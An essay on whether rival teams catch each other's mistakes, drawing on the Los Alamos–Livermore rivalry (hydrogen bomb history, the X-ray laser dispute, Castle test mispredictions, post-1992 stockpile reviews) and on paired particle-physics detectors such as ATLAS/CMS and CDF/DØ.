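Before 1951 nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb work. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a chapter of a history of the early program, identifies computing and the supply of tritium as the two obvious obstacles. A more basic difficulty was that the fusion reaction might start and then die out. In March 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the solution, which was to compress the fusion fuel with radiation from a fission explosion. Los Alamos proved the idea at full scale in the Mike test of November 1952.

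| Date | Event | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | Key design idea | Teller and Ulam, at Los Alamos |
| May 1951 | George test ignites a small amount of fusion fuel | Los Alamos, with measurements by the Berkeley team |
| September 1952 | Livermore opens | 123 staff, mainly to support Los Alamos |
| November 1952 | Mike, the first full test | Los Alamos |
| 1953–1954 | Livermore's first designs fail | Livermore |
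| Spring 1954 | Tests of three deliverable hydrogen bombs | Los Alamos |
| 1955 | Livermore's designs begin to succeed | Livermore |

Livermore therefore opened a year and a half after the key idea and only two months before the Mike test. In September 1954 Bradbury told reporters that Los Alamos had developed every successful thermonuclear weapon in existence. He was defending his laboratory against a book that had questioned the loyalty of its staff, but Livermore's test results support his claim.

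Los Alamos moved to a six-day week in March 1950, soon after Truman's order and well before the campaign for a second laboratory reached its height. Its number of theoreticians also rose by more than half between 1949 and 1950. The Soviet bomb and Truman's order are enough to explain both changes. The threat of a rival, raised by Teller's campaign, may have added some pressure in 1951 and 1952, but there is no good way to measure it. Berkeley's clearest contribution to the hydrogen bomb before the Mike test was its work on the George test, in which it helped Los Alamos rather than competing with it.

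A rival laboratory created by the government in 1946 might not have helped. Bradbury thought that an early program devoted entirely to the hydrogen bomb would have failed, because the bomb needed much better fission bombs to ignite its fuel. He conceded that this was only an educated guess. The rival's value would also have depended on whether it found the March 1951 idea sooner, which nobody can know. But the government would have been dividing a very small number of theoreticians between two laboratories.

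### Three years before a success

Livermore's early designs, tested in Nevada in 1953 and at Bikini Atoll in 1954, produced far smaller explosions than their designers expected. Relations with Los Alamos were already poor. The press had wrongly credited Livermore with the Mike test, and Bartman reports that Los Alamos scientists were gleeful when Livermore's first two tests fizzled.

The National Academies treat the failures as a sign that Livermore was taking a fresh look at weapon design. Hacker describes novices reworking ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. Bradbury was harsher, writing in his private notes that three Livermore experiments had failed because the work was not detailed, patient or accurate enough. All three explanations could be true, because a new team that avoids established methods will take more technical risks and make more beginner's mistakes. The failures alone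 don't establish whether the unfamiliar ideas were bad or whether inexperienced people had carried them out badly.

The failures had little effect on Livermore's funding. By its second anniversary, the laboratory had well over a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million, twice that of the year before. Its designs began to succeed in tests and meet military requirements in 1955, about three years after it opened. If the AEC had judged Livermore by its first few tests, it would have closed the laboratory before getting a useful weapon from it. Continuing to fund a struggling second team is expensive, and a sponsor cannot know in advance whether the team is learning or is just not very good.

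### The rule against duplication

Los Alamos and Livermore had nearly identical missions but developed different kinds of weapons. Sybil Francis tried to explain why in her doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Warhead politics* (1995). She identifies four influences on the laboratories: military demand for weapons, congressional support for competition, Livermore's position as the "second lab", and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work.

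The informal rule made it difficult for Livermore to justify its budget by duplicating Los Alamos's work. Livermore took on the role of the laboratory for new ideas and looked for ways to make weapons smaller. It developed narrower fission weapons that needed less nuclear material and concentrated its hydrogen bomb work on compact designs. Its first assignments included warheads for tactical missiles and a nuclear shell for a 155-millimetre howitzer.

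A sponsor looking for better designs gains more from a second laboratory if it tries different approaches from the first. Suppose that ten approaches look possible, only one will work, and each laboratory has time to try three. One laboratory has a 30% chance of finding the one that works. If a second laboratory tries the same three, the chance is still 30%. If it picks three at random, both laboratories miss 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so the chance of success rises to 51%. If it avoids the first laboratory's three, the chance is 60%.

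In practice, two good teams would probably both begin with whatever most experts thought promising rather than choose at random, so the result would be closer to 30% than to 51%. To make a search much wider, the sponsor must therefore pay for a second team and also give it a reason to look somewhere else. At Livermore, the informal rule provided that reason.

The rule against duplication left Livermore with ideas that Los Alamos had considered less promising. It also made the two laboratories' results harder to compare, since different warheads can give different yields even when neither laboratory has made a mistake. Such a rule helps a sponsor find better designs, but it can weaken independent replication.

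### Polaris and the design competitions

Livermore established its reputation with the warhead for Polaris, the US Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile. In 1956 Teller told a Navy conference at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, that within five years Livermore could design a one-megaton warhead that would fit on such a missile. According to Bartman, the warhead would have to be less than a tenth of the size of any comparable weapon yet built. In Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry*, Bruce Goodwin, who later headed Livermore's weapons program, recalls that Teller's promise made the whole room stop. The Navy deployed the first Polaris missiles with Livermore's W47 warhead in 1960, within Teller's deadline.

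Polaris fits Francis's explanation well. Livermore had been investigating small hydrogen bombs since at least 1954, partly because it needed a specialty of its own. When the Navy wanted a missile that could fit inside a submarine, Livermore had already started on the hardest part, a small warhead.

For most of the Cold War, the laboratories also competed for specific assignments. The National Academies count more than 50 formal design competitions. Each covered the whole process of designing, engineering, making and testing a prototype, and the weapons factories then produced the winning designs. Each laboratory had its own partner for the non-nuclear parts, because Sandia had opened a branch next to Livermore in 1956. The branch took pride in designing systems different from those of its parent in Albuquerque, but it still relied on Albuquerque for components such as the radar. The two sides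 therefore shared expertise on some parts of the warheads they were competing to design.

The National Academies credit this competition with large reductions in the size and weight of hydrogen weapons. The later contest for the W88, a submarine missile warhead, led both the winning and losing laboratories to make notable reductions. The National Academies also credit the laboratories' different approaches with safety improvements, including a type of high explosive that is much less likely to go off in an accident.

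The two competing laboratories produced impressive designs, but the record is weaker evidence that they did better than a single laboratory with the combined budget would have, because the United States never had one to compare them with. The National Academies relied partly on its study members' own experience and on discussions with laboratory experts, some of whom had reason to think well of the system. The W47 is stronger evidence that competition helped than the number of competitions is. Teller publicly set a target that surprised the experts in the room, and his laboratory met it. Even so, Los Alamos might have reached the same point a few years later if the Navy had asked.

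### The second Soviet laboratory

The Soviet Union also had two weapons laboratories. It founded the first at Sarov in 1946 and opened the second in 1955 in the Urals, in the closed town now called Snezhinsk. Accounts of the second laboratory's founding usually say that the Soviet leadership wanted competition for Sarov and a reserve laboratory, farther from the country's western borders, in case war destroyed the first.

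The need for a reserve might have justified the cost by itself, so it is hard to infer how much the Soviet leadership valued rivalry. Many of the new Soviet laboratory's first scientists also came from Sarov, whereas Livermore began mainly with physicists from Berkeley, so the Soviet laboratory probably started with more of its older rival's methods and assumptions than Livermore did. The Soviet case also cannot show what a single laboratory would have achieved, because both superpowers had two for most of the Cold War.

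### Did competition create demand for more weapons?

Smaller, lighter warheads benefited the sponsor only if it needed them. The armed forces set the requirements but depended on the laboratories to tell them what was possible, and each laboratory needed new assignments to keep its designers busy. At Woods Hole, for example, Teller promised his laboratory's customer much more than it had expected.

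Francis's thesis examines the laboratories' part in the arms race, and a 2011 press article about her research is titled *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race*. Bartman repeats a Livermore scientist's joke from the 1980s that the Soviets were the competition and Los Alamos was the enemy. Before the United States suspended testing in 1958, Bradbury complained that Los Alamos had become too absorbed in producing weapon designs and should do more general science.

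But much of the demand did not come from the rivalry. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb more than two years before Livermore existed. The Defense Department asked for a deliverable hydrogen bomb by 1954 immediately after the Mike test in November 1952, before Livermore had tested any design. Francis also lists military demand among the forces that shaped the laboratories, so the laboratories and military demand influenced each other.

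*Eternal Hunger*, an undergraduate thesis by Zupo, argues that Livermore is itself a driver of today's nuclear arms race. A critic could say much the same of a weapons laboratory without a competitor, since it would also have wanted work. Rivalry adds a more specific danger, because if one laboratory advises against a new weapon, the other can offer to build it and take the assignment. Each therefore has less reason to be cautious. The armed forces could have protected themselves by deciding independently which weapons they needed, but this was difficult when most of the people who could say what a new design would do worked for one of the two competing laboratories.

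## Did the rival laboratory catch mistakes the first one missed?

Los Alamos and Livermore caught few of each other's errors during the Cold War, even though each had designers who could judge the other's warheads. The armed forces could seldom judge a new warhead without help from the people who had designed it. Los Alamos found an error of its own in 1950, before it had a rival. In 1954 both laboratories made badly wrong predictions, and neither noticed until the bombs went off. In the 1980s Los Alamos helped to expose a large error at Livermore.

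### Livermore's X-ray laser

In the late 1970s physicists at Livermore began work on a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. A bomb surrounded by thin rods would explode in space, and the rods would send beams of X-rays at Soviet missiles in the instant before the blast destroyed the rods. One bomb might in principle destroy dozens of missiles. The project, called Excalibur, attracted far more attention after March 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop missile defences.

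Livermore tested the idea underground in November 1980 and believed it had worked. The instruments failed in a second test in March 1983, but a third test that December appeared to produce a laser beam. Six days later Edward Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the President's science adviser, that three of the measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering.

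The first doubts about the measurements came from inside Livermore. Soon after Teller's letter, George Maenchen, a scientist at the laboratory, pointed out a flaw in the detectors. They recorded the brightness of beryllium reflectors that the laser beams were supposed to strike. But the bomb also heated the reflectors, which might then glow by themselves, and nobody had calibrated the detectors to distinguish that glow from the laser's light.

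In August 1984 Los Alamos added an X-ray laser to one of its own underground tests and measured the output by different methods. The results suggested little or no laser action. Paul Robinson, a senior manager at Los Alamos, wrote to Livermore that his laboratory doubted anyone had demonstrated an X-ray laser.

Teller's claims nevertheless grew. In December 1984 he wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a much brighter version of the X-ray laser called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down every Soviet land-based missile in its view. Super-Excalibur was still mostly theory, and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test. A test in March 1985 seemed to go very well, and in April Lowell Wood, Teller's protégé, briefed the director of the CIA, William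 Casey.

Physicists at Los Alamos then reviewed the March results and noticed the problem Maenchen had described. They added the missing calibration to a test they were already running, and found that oxygen in the reflectors glowed when heated and gave a false signal. Livermore revised its results that summer. An internal review at Livermore and a separate review by JASON, a group of outside scientists, also concluded in 1985 that the evidence for the laser did not hold up. The government cut the budget sharply in 1988, and the project ended in 1992.

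The National Academies give Los Alamos slightly too much credit when they describe this as a famous case in which it showed Livermore's concept to be infeasible. A Livermore scientist had spotted the flaw first, and correcting the measurements removed the evidence that the laser worked but did not prove that no such laser could work. Los Alamos still contributed something the other critics could not. Maenchen could warn that the readings might be wrong, and JASON could study the data, but only another weapons laboratory could put a laser beside a nuclear explosion and measure it with different instruments.

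Livermore could run full-scale nuclear tests throughout, but they did not settle the argument, because a test is decisive only if it measures what is in dispute. A warhead's yield is hard to mistake, but the brightness of an X-ray beam is a faint signal in the middle of an explosion, and the detectors produced wrong results for more than a year.

### Woodruff's unsent letters

Roy Woodruff, the Livermore associate director responsible for the laser, thought that Teller was overselling it. In December 1983 he drafted a letter to Keyworth that changed "quantitative" agreement to "qualitative" and said the laser was not ready for engineering. In January 1985 he drafted a letter to Nitze about the desk-sized weapon, writing that it was "not impossible, but very unlikely" that Livermore would ever develop something close to it. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that he not send either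 letter, and he didn't. Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985 and filed a grievance in 1987. A congressman then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, to look into the claims.

GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) found that Livermore officials, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he objected to. About two weeks after drafting his correction to Keyworth, Woodruff sent Keyworth and other officials a memorandum describing two of Teller's three measurements as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". He added that Livermore needed more data before anyone could judge whether a weapon was feasible. Soon after Teller's letters of December 1984, Woodruff and his colleagues began to mention Super-Excalibur's brightness in their briefings, though they gave no date for achieving it.

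Batzel had only partly silenced Woodruff. Woodruff met Keyworth in February 1984, and a year later he spent about two hours with Nitze, going through Teller's letter in detail. But he left Nitze nothing in writing, and he never got to put his case to McFarlane or Casey.

GAO did not decide whose claims were right. Its staff compared Teller's and Wood's statements with official ones that they did not verify, and the Livermore scientists they interviewed disagreed about whether Teller's and Wood's were accurate. The similarity between the two sets of claims therefore does not vindicate Teller, since they could both have been too optimistic. Woodruff objected to how far his colleagues went beyond the data, but some of the data were also wrong. Wood's briefing to the CIA relied on test results that Livermore later found to be incorrect, and the leader of the laser program told GAO that the laboratory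 had believed those results too.

Los Alamos had some part in this optimism. Staff from Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia prepared a development plan, which Livermore submitted in May 1984. It indicated that the laser could reach Excalibur's brightness goal in the foreseeable future. Three months later, a Los Alamos test cast doubt on whether there was a laser at all. The Los Alamos staff who helped write the plan may not have run the test, but a sponsor who read only the plan would have thought that both laboratories agreed.

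The Department of Energy, which by then ran the weapons program, chose George Dacey, the president of Sandia, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore, to investigate Woodruff's complaint. They concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had presented their views as their own. Dacey thought Batzel had acted within his authority, but conceded that the record would have been more complete with more of Woodruff's views in writing. Neither investigator came from Los Alamos, the laboratory best placed to judge whether the claims were true.

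### Did competition for money encourage the claims?

Teller thought rivalry was a good safeguard. Bartman quotes Teller as saying of a dispute in the 1970s that the laboratories "need each other to keep each other honest." In the X-ray laser case, one laboratory did correct the other, but their competition may also have given Livermore a reason to exaggerate.

Congress directed $10 million to each laboratory for tests of entirely new weapons concepts, and Livermore then carried out its 1980 laser test. Livermore had made its name with new ideas, so it had a strong interest in a weapon that nobody else possessed. Even Woodruff's correction was partly a request for money. In his unsent letter to Nitze, he wrote that Livermore could not reach Excalibur's goal that century with its current funding, but could do so in the foreseeable future with about $150 million a year for several years. Batzel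 told GAO that he had no problem with Woodruff's comments on the laser but objected to his bringing up the budget outside the normal process.

But Livermore was competing for SDI money with groups promoting orbiting interceptors and chemical lasers, as well as with Los Alamos. According to Foster, the officials who heard Teller and Wood found their presentations no different from those of other experts promoting visionary technologies, and did not feel misled. A single national weapons laboratory would have faced the same temptation to overpromise, and Teller had been making bold promises since long before SDI. The rivalry with Los Alamos probably added to the pressure, but the sudden availability of money for missile defence looks like the larger cause.

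Los Alamos was also developing a nuclear anti-missile weapon, so unlike a neutral reviewer, it had a competitive motive to look for flaws in Excalibur. That motive is also a reason for a sponsor to check a rival's criticism as carefully as the original claim. In this case, Livermore's own review and JASON's supported the criticism.

### Ulam's calculations inside Los Alamos

In 1950, without any rival, Los Alamos had corrected a mistake at least as important. The Super, Teller's first concept for a hydrogen bomb, needed tritium, which was extremely scarce. In March 1950 the laboratory asked for 250 to 350 grams by late 1951. At the time, a Hanford reactor working part-time on tritium might have made 40 to 50 grams a year.

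*Igniting the Light Elements* (Fitzpatrick 1999) reports that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his group at Los Alamos calculated that the Super had little chance of igniting without nearly a kilogram of tritium. Teller's own committee on hydrogen weapons reviewed the result a month later and concluded that the device would need even more. In November Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, told the Atomic Energy Commission that the original approach was much less likely to succeed than it had seemed, and that without new ideas success was distant at best. The following March, Ulam and Teller found a different design that worked.

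This check was easier than checking the X-ray laser for several reasons. The question had a numerical answer, and the government was about to spend large sums on reactors that depended on the answer. The laboratory's director was not strongly attached to the Super. Perhaps most importantly, Teller's committee accepted the calculation even though it undermined the project he had championed for years.

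A second laboratory might not have been more candid, because a scientist who doubts a project can find it as hard to speak up at a laboratory that stands to gain from it as at the one that proposed it. In October 1949 Ernest Lawrence, who wanted a larger part for Berkeley in the hydrogen bomb program, sent the physicist Robert Serber to argue for a Berkeley reactor before the Commission's scientific advisers. Serber privately believed that the Super "wouldn't work under any circumstances," but by Fitzpatrick's account he was still obliged to pass on Lawrence's ideas.

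The check at Los Alamos came late. Teller had been working on the idea since the war, and President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, before Ulam presented his group's results. A rival team with enough good mathematicians might have found the problem sooner, but there were very few such people. Still, the episode shows that a single laboratory can overturn its favourite idea when its staff are free to test it and its director will listen.

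### The wrong predictions of 1954

In the spring of 1954 the United States tested a series of hydrogen bombs in the Marshall Islands under the code name Castle. Two of them had yields far from those predicted. The yields below are in megatons. One megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.

| Test | Laboratory | Predicted yield | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | Los Alamos | About 6 megatons | 15 megatons |
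| Koon | Livermore | About 1 megaton | 0.11 megatons |

Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted, and Koon produced about a ninth of its expected yield. The second American weapons laboratory had existed for a year and a half by then, but it had not prevented either error.

The two laboratories were working on different devices, in keeping with the informal rule against duplication, so neither produced a second prediction to compare with the other's. They also had no routine for reviewing each other's work. According to the National Academies, they did so especially after failed tests. The sponsor had not arranged for anyone from the other laboratory to look for errors, though such a reviewer might have shared the designers' assumptions and missed both errors anyway.

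The tests revealed the errors immediately, but a test reveals a mistake by letting it happen, which can cause harm. Fallout from Bravo contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Earlier review, even by a fallible rival, could in principle have caught the error before anyone was hurt.

### What replaced the nuclear test

The United States carried out its last nuclear test, code-named Divider, on 23 September 1992, using a weapon designed at Los Alamos. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence*, Michael Bernardin, a former head of weapons physics there, says that confidence in the weapons has since come from the Annual Assessment. For this assessment, the laboratory directors report every year on whether each type of warhead remains safe and reliable.

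The loss was serious, but the designers had never learned everything from tests. The United States had conducted 1,032 tests by 1992, but Miller (2025) writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests". George Miller succeeded Woodruff as associate director at Livermore, so he knows the subject firsthand and has a long attachment to the program he is defending. He argues that there were never enough tests to cover all the conditions in which a weapon might have to work, and that the laboratories almost always had to alter a warhead to test it. A test could reveal the yield but seldom why the device had behaved as it did, so experts had to infer the rest from calculations and other experiments.

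Beginning in the 1960s, Livermore's scientists applied their new simulations to past tests and found that some of the energy they expected seemed to be missing, as if the explosions broke the law of conservation of energy. Designers at both laboratories worked around the discrepancy for about three decades, and neither laboratory explained it while testing continued. Bartman reports that a Livermore team under Omar Hurricane solved the problem with experiments that began in the early 2000s.

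Without new tests, the laboratories rely on simulations and on each other. They use different computer codes and different physical models, including different equations for how plutonium behaves under pressure. If the two teams get similar results, both laboratories tend to trust those results. If the results differ, they look for the reason, and the National Academies say this improves their understanding of the weapon. Mark Herrmann, a Livermore program director, told Bartman that the laboratories deliberately keep their codes separate. They share a supercomputer, Sierra, and divide its time equally with Sandia.

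Sharing a machine matters much less than sharing a code. It also matters less than sharing the archive of past tests that both laboratories use to check their codes. If that archive is misleading about some condition, both codes could give the same wrong answer, which would be a common-cause failure.

The laboratories have tried several forms of review since 1992, some of them much more independent than others:

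| Arrangement | Date | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Dual revalidation of the W76, a Navy warhead | 1996–1997 | Two separate teams, one from each design laboratory with its Sandia partner, assess the whole warhead |
| Transfer of the W80, a cruise missile warhead | From 2001 | Livermore takes over a Los Alamos design and has to re-examine it, and Los Alamos reviews Livermore's work |
| Red teams | Required by law from 2003 | Experts from all three laboratories challenge a design team's assessment and report to the laboratory's director |
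| Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process (INWAP) | From 2008 | A team at one laboratory assesses the other's warheads with its own models and reports to the other's director |

The W76 exercise came closest to independent replication, since two teams studied the same warhead in depth and reached their own conclusions. The program replaced it with smaller reviews that people considered less cumbersome. Under INWAP, the director of the laboratory responsible for a warhead chooses which issues the other laboratory's team examines. The team reports directly to that director, who considers its report alongside the design team's response before writing the annual letter to the government.

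This would have given Los Alamos a regular way to challenge Livermore's work in the 1980s. It might not have solved Woodruff's problem, because his director did not pass on his letters. A review that reports to the head of the laboratory being reviewed still depends on that person to pass on bad news.

Sandia can still test the non-nuclear parts of a warhead, so its reviews serve more to control costs and avoid expensive trials than to replace a missing test. They also involve fewer outsiders, partly because no other American organisation has Sandia's full range of expertise. Los Alamos and Livermore need rigorous review more than Sandia does, and each has a true peer in the other to provide it.

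### The National Academies' verdict in 2015

The National Academies looked for errors that peer review had caught and found few examples of major changes of course. The more important examples included a better understanding of how plutonium behaves and ages. They also looked for problems that review had missed and found no clear cases.

A short list of known misses would be weak evidence that the reviews worked well. Before 1992 a test could expose an error that everyone had overlooked. Since then, an error that both laboratories miss may stay hidden, so the list would probably be short even if the reviews were mediocre. The committee also got many of its examples from the laboratories. Its judgement that review was in good health is best read as a judgement about the process, which it could observe, rather than about how many errors remained.

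The committee said the list of successes was short partly because the designers are very good and usually right. It also argued that much of the benefit comes before the review begins, because designers who expect expert questioning recalculate everything and are more likely than the reviewers to find a subtle mistake. If this is correct, counting the errors that a rival reports will understate the rival's value. It also becomes harder to show that the reviewer must come from a second laboratory, since a demanding colleague in the same laboratory might prompt the same preparation. The committee answered that reviewers who are too close to a program may miss its weaknesses, and that people with different experience help prevent groupthink.

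The two laboratories were also at risk of becoming more alike. Staff moved between them, and the government encouraged them to cooperate and share codes and methods. This saves money and can improve each laboratory's work, but the program gradually loses its independent second opinion. The committee recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep independent design teams with different approaches, and accepted that this would cost more. It also wanted both laboratories to write short rules for when and how to hold reviews, and wanted Sandia to use more outside experts.

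Review and competition can interfere with each other if the sponsor manages them badly. In the 2000s the laboratories competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which they were supposed to be able to certify without a nuclear test. Both produced original designs, but neither had a proper chance to criticise the other's design or answer criticism of its own before presenting to NNSA and potential users. The exercise left deep resentment. The committee recommended that NNSA publish its requirements and selection criteria before any work starts, and let the laboratories review each other's designs before outsiders see them.

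Although peer review was working well, the committee proposed regular design competitions between the laboratories, perhaps one every five years. Each would produce a real prototype, but without a nuclear explosion or any intention of adding the weapon to the stockpile. The committee was mainly concerned that the United States might lose the ability to design and build a new warhead if threats changed. Studies on paper had not exercised the full range of skills, from conceiving a weapon to building one, and the people who had those skills were retiring. The committee also thought competitions would help the laboratories understand foreign weapons and repair ageing American ones.

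The committee acknowledged that critics might see the proposal as preparing for new weapons and encouraging an arms race. A prototype could show that a design was hard to manufacture, but not whether its nuclear part would perform as predicted, so a modern competition would be much less useful than a Cold War one for finding the better bomb. Its main value would be keeping designers in practice, and the committee thought the extra cost would be modest because the laboratories already employed them.

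### The debate in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Mark Schneider, an advocate of nuclear testing, argued that American weapons were becoming less reliable without it. He also claimed that certification had become partly political and that "vested interests" had developed at the laboratories. His claims challenge the whole system of cross-checking, because two reviewers with the same interest may make the same misjudgement. Los Alamos and Livermore compete for some things, but both receive money for maintaining weapons without tests.

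Miller replied in November 2025 that the annual assessments still found no technical need for a test. He pointed out that the directors of all three laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces each assess the question independently, and that the commander does not depend on a laboratory's budget. Schneider's argument about motives is not conclusive, since new tests would also bring the laboratories work. But Miller also wrote that most of the program's successes remain classified, so outsiders cannot check much of his case.

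The work under review is also changing. Until recently the laboratories were mostly refurbishing warheads they had tested before 1992. Miller says they are just beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from any tested weapon but remain close to what past tests covered. Livermore's W87-1, which was due to enter production in 2030, will be the first warhead since the Cold War with entirely new parts, although its design draws on earlier ones.

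Fewer of the people who review these weapons now have seen a test prove them wrong. In 2015 the National Academies expected that within about a decade the laboratories would have no scientists or engineers left with hands-on experience of nuclear design and testing. Someone who was 30 at the time of the last test turned 64 in 2026.

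## What do two independent detectors on one collider catch?

Los Alamos and Livermore usually designed different warheads, so they seldom had two answers to the same question to compare. Physicists at large particle colliders get two answers by building two general-purpose detectors on one machine and having a separate team run each one to search for the same particles. The teams publish their results, including many of their disagreements, so outsiders can see far more of what each team caught than they can at the weapons laboratories.

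### Inside a collider detector

A collider accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions and makes them cross inside a detector. The energy of a collision can create heavy particles, but most of these decay almost immediately, so physicists infer their existence from the lighter particles that fly out.

*Experimental Facilities at the High Energy Frontier* (Jenni, 2017) describes the layout that general-purpose detectors at proton colliders have followed since the early 1980s. Cylindrical layers surround the point where the beams cross. The innermost layer, the tracker, records how charged particles bend in a magnetic field, which gives their momentum. Calorimeters around it stop most particles and measure their energy. Muons, heavier relatives of the electron, pass through the calorimeters and leave signals in the outermost layer. If the momentum at right angles to the beams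 does not add up to zero, something such as a neutrino has escaped undetected.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) produces about a billion proton collisions a second. At the time of the lectures, its detectors could record only a few hundred of them. Within a fraction of a second, electronics and computers select which collisions to keep, and the rest are lost for good. Each team must therefore decide in advance which collisions might be interesting, and a second team that chooses differently may keep something the first throws away.

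### When does an excess count as a discovery?

A new particle often appears as a bump in a graph, where a detector has recorded more events at one mass than known processes should produce. Suppose known processes should produce 100 events in some range of mass. Chance typically makes the number vary by about 10 (the square root of 100), which physicists call one standard deviation. If the detector records 130 events, the excess is three standard deviations. Chance would produce an excess at least that large about once in 740 tries, and one of at least five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million. By convention, physicists treat three standard deviations as evidence for a new particle and five as a discovery.

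A threshold of five standard deviations makes sense because each team looks in many places. If a team checks 100 separate mass ranges, the chance of finding at least one excess of three standard deviations is about 13%, even when there is nothing new to find. A second detector helps because its team needs to test only the range where the first team found an excess. The chance that luck will produce a matching excess there is about one in 740.

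These figures account only for chance. They are valid only if the team was right to expect 100 events and measured the energies correctly. If it got either wrong, more data can make a false bump look more significant. A second detector can expose such a mistake, unless the second team made it too.

### How ATLAS and CMS differ

CERN chose its two detectors by competition. Four groups presented general-purpose designs in 1992, and in 1993 a review committee selected ATLAS and CMS from the three that had submitted formal proposals. Bunches of protons would cross every 25 nanoseconds, with about 20 collisions overlapping each time. Nobody had ever run a detector in such conditions, so the designers had to rely heavily on simulation. Grannis and Montgomery note that the two teams arrived at quite different solutions.

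| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | A thin coil around the tracker, and very large ring-shaped magnets outside the calorimeters | One large, powerful coil that contains the tracker and most of the calorimeters |
| Tracker | Silicon near the centre, then gas-filled straw tubes that record many points on each path | Silicon throughout, with fewer but more precise points |
| Calorimeter for electrons and photons | Layers of absorber in liquid argon | Lead tungstate crystals |
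| Muon detectors | Spread through the field of the ring-shaped magnets | Packed between layers of iron around the coil |
| Staff | About 3,000 physicists | About 3,000 physicists |

The differences gave CERN some insurance. Nobody had built an all-silicon tracker like the one in CMS, and if it had failed, ATLAS would still have had its straw tubes. Both designs worked, and their performance was very similar.

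Different equipment also tends to go wrong in different ways. The CMS crystals measure energy very precisely, but only if the team controls the temperature and humidity of thousands of them. A drift in the crystals would distort CMS's measurements of photons but leave ATLAS's liquid argon unaffected. Grannis and Montgomery suspect that having two sets of people may matter even more than two sets of hardware. Each team invents its own methods for calibrating its instruments and separating overlapping collisions, and after publication each can borrow the other's best ideas.

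### Keeping the teams apart

CERN's *ATLAS and CMS celebrate their 25th anniversaries* (2017) calls the two collaborations "the best of friends and competitors all at once". They have separate leaders, members and approval procedures. During the search for the Higgs boson, the last undiscovered particle in the Standard Model (the main theory of particle physics), they kept their unfinished results from each other. CERN's *The long hunt for the Higgs boson*, an essay by an early ATLAS member, says the work went on "somewhat secretly between two competing experiments". If one team had known that the other had a bump in its data at a particular mass, it might have worked harder to find one there and been slower to question it.

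Each team also hid some of its results from its own members. In a blinded analysis, physicists hide the part of the data where the new particle would appear. They use simulations and the remaining data to decide which events to select and how many to expect from known processes, and they look at the hidden part only after fixing these rules. For a measurement, they can instead have a computer add a secret random number to the answer and remove it at the end, so that nobody can steer the analysis towards an expected value.

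The essay gives an example of what blinding is meant to prevent. In the summer and autumn of 2011, as the detectors became sensitive enough to show evidence of the Higgs boson, a few small groups adjusted their selections in ways that exaggerated chance excesses, perhaps without realising it. The collaborations contained these episodes fairly easily through blinding, detailed cross-checks of the expected background, and demanding internal review.

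So a single team of 3,000 can catch many of its own mistakes, but internal review had limits. The essay's author could not skim all the draft papers that would carry his name, and hundreds of people attended the most important approval meetings. Grannis and Montgomery add that modern collaborations try to speak with a common voice, which makes it harder for members who doubt a result to be heard. Blinding also has limits, because hiding the answer from a team does not correct its misunderstanding of the detector.

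### Finding the Higgs boson twice

On 4 July 2012 the two teams announced their results at CERN. CMS reported a new particle with a significance of 4.9 standard deviations, and ATLAS reported one with 5.0. Both put its mass at about 125 or 126 GeV. (A proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV.) In the papers they published that September, the significance was 5.0 for CMS and 5.9 for ATLAS, which had added another type of decay to its analysis.

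Having two detectors made several kinds of error in the discovery unlikely, although neither team caught a mistake by the other. A fluke would have had to occur in both detectors at almost the same mass, and a fault in one detector's crystals could not have produced a bump in the other's liquid argon. Michael Tuts, an ATLAS physicist, says in Inverse's *By coming together, 3,000 scientists changed the course of physics forever* that two sightings of the same phenomenon give much greater confidence that it is real. With only one detector, CERN would have had to announce the particle on a result right at the threshold for discovery, with no other machine able to confirm it soon.

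### Mistakes that CDF and DØ caught

The best evidence of one team catching errors in another's work comes from the Tevatron, which closed in 2011. Its two general-purpose detectors were CDF, which began taking data in 1987, and DØ, which recorded its first collisions in 1992. Grannis and Montgomery, both DØ veterans, based their paper on a talk at a workshop promoting a second detector for another collider.

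In 2011 CDF reported a bump at 144 GeV in the combined mass of two jets (sprays of particles) produced alongside a W boson, a carrier of the weak nuclear force. The bump had a significance of a little over three standard deviations, and no particle in the Standard Model could explain it. DØ repeated the analysis with nearly the same procedure and found no bump. It put the likelihood of such a particle at less than one in 100,000. Because the procedures were so similar, the disagreement suggested that the bump came from something specific to CDF's data or detector. CDF later analysed its full data with better corrections for jet energies, and the bump disappeared.

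CDF had reported what physicists called "ghost muons", which seemed to originate more than 1.5 centimetres from the collision point, much farther than known particles could easily explain. They made up about 12% of the muons in CDF's study. DØ looked for them and measured their share as 0.4%, with an uncertainty of 0.6 percentage points, which is consistent with none.

In the third case, CDF corrected DØ. In 2008 DØ announced that it had discovered the Omega-b, a heavy relative of the proton, with a mass of 6,165 MeV. A year later CDF found what should have been the same particle at 6,054 MeV. The gap was about six times the combined uncertainty, so chance was an unlikely explanation. LHCb, a specialised detector at the LHC, later measured 6,046 MeV, in agreement with CDF. In 2015 DØ conceded that physicists should disregard its result, although it had never found the mistake.

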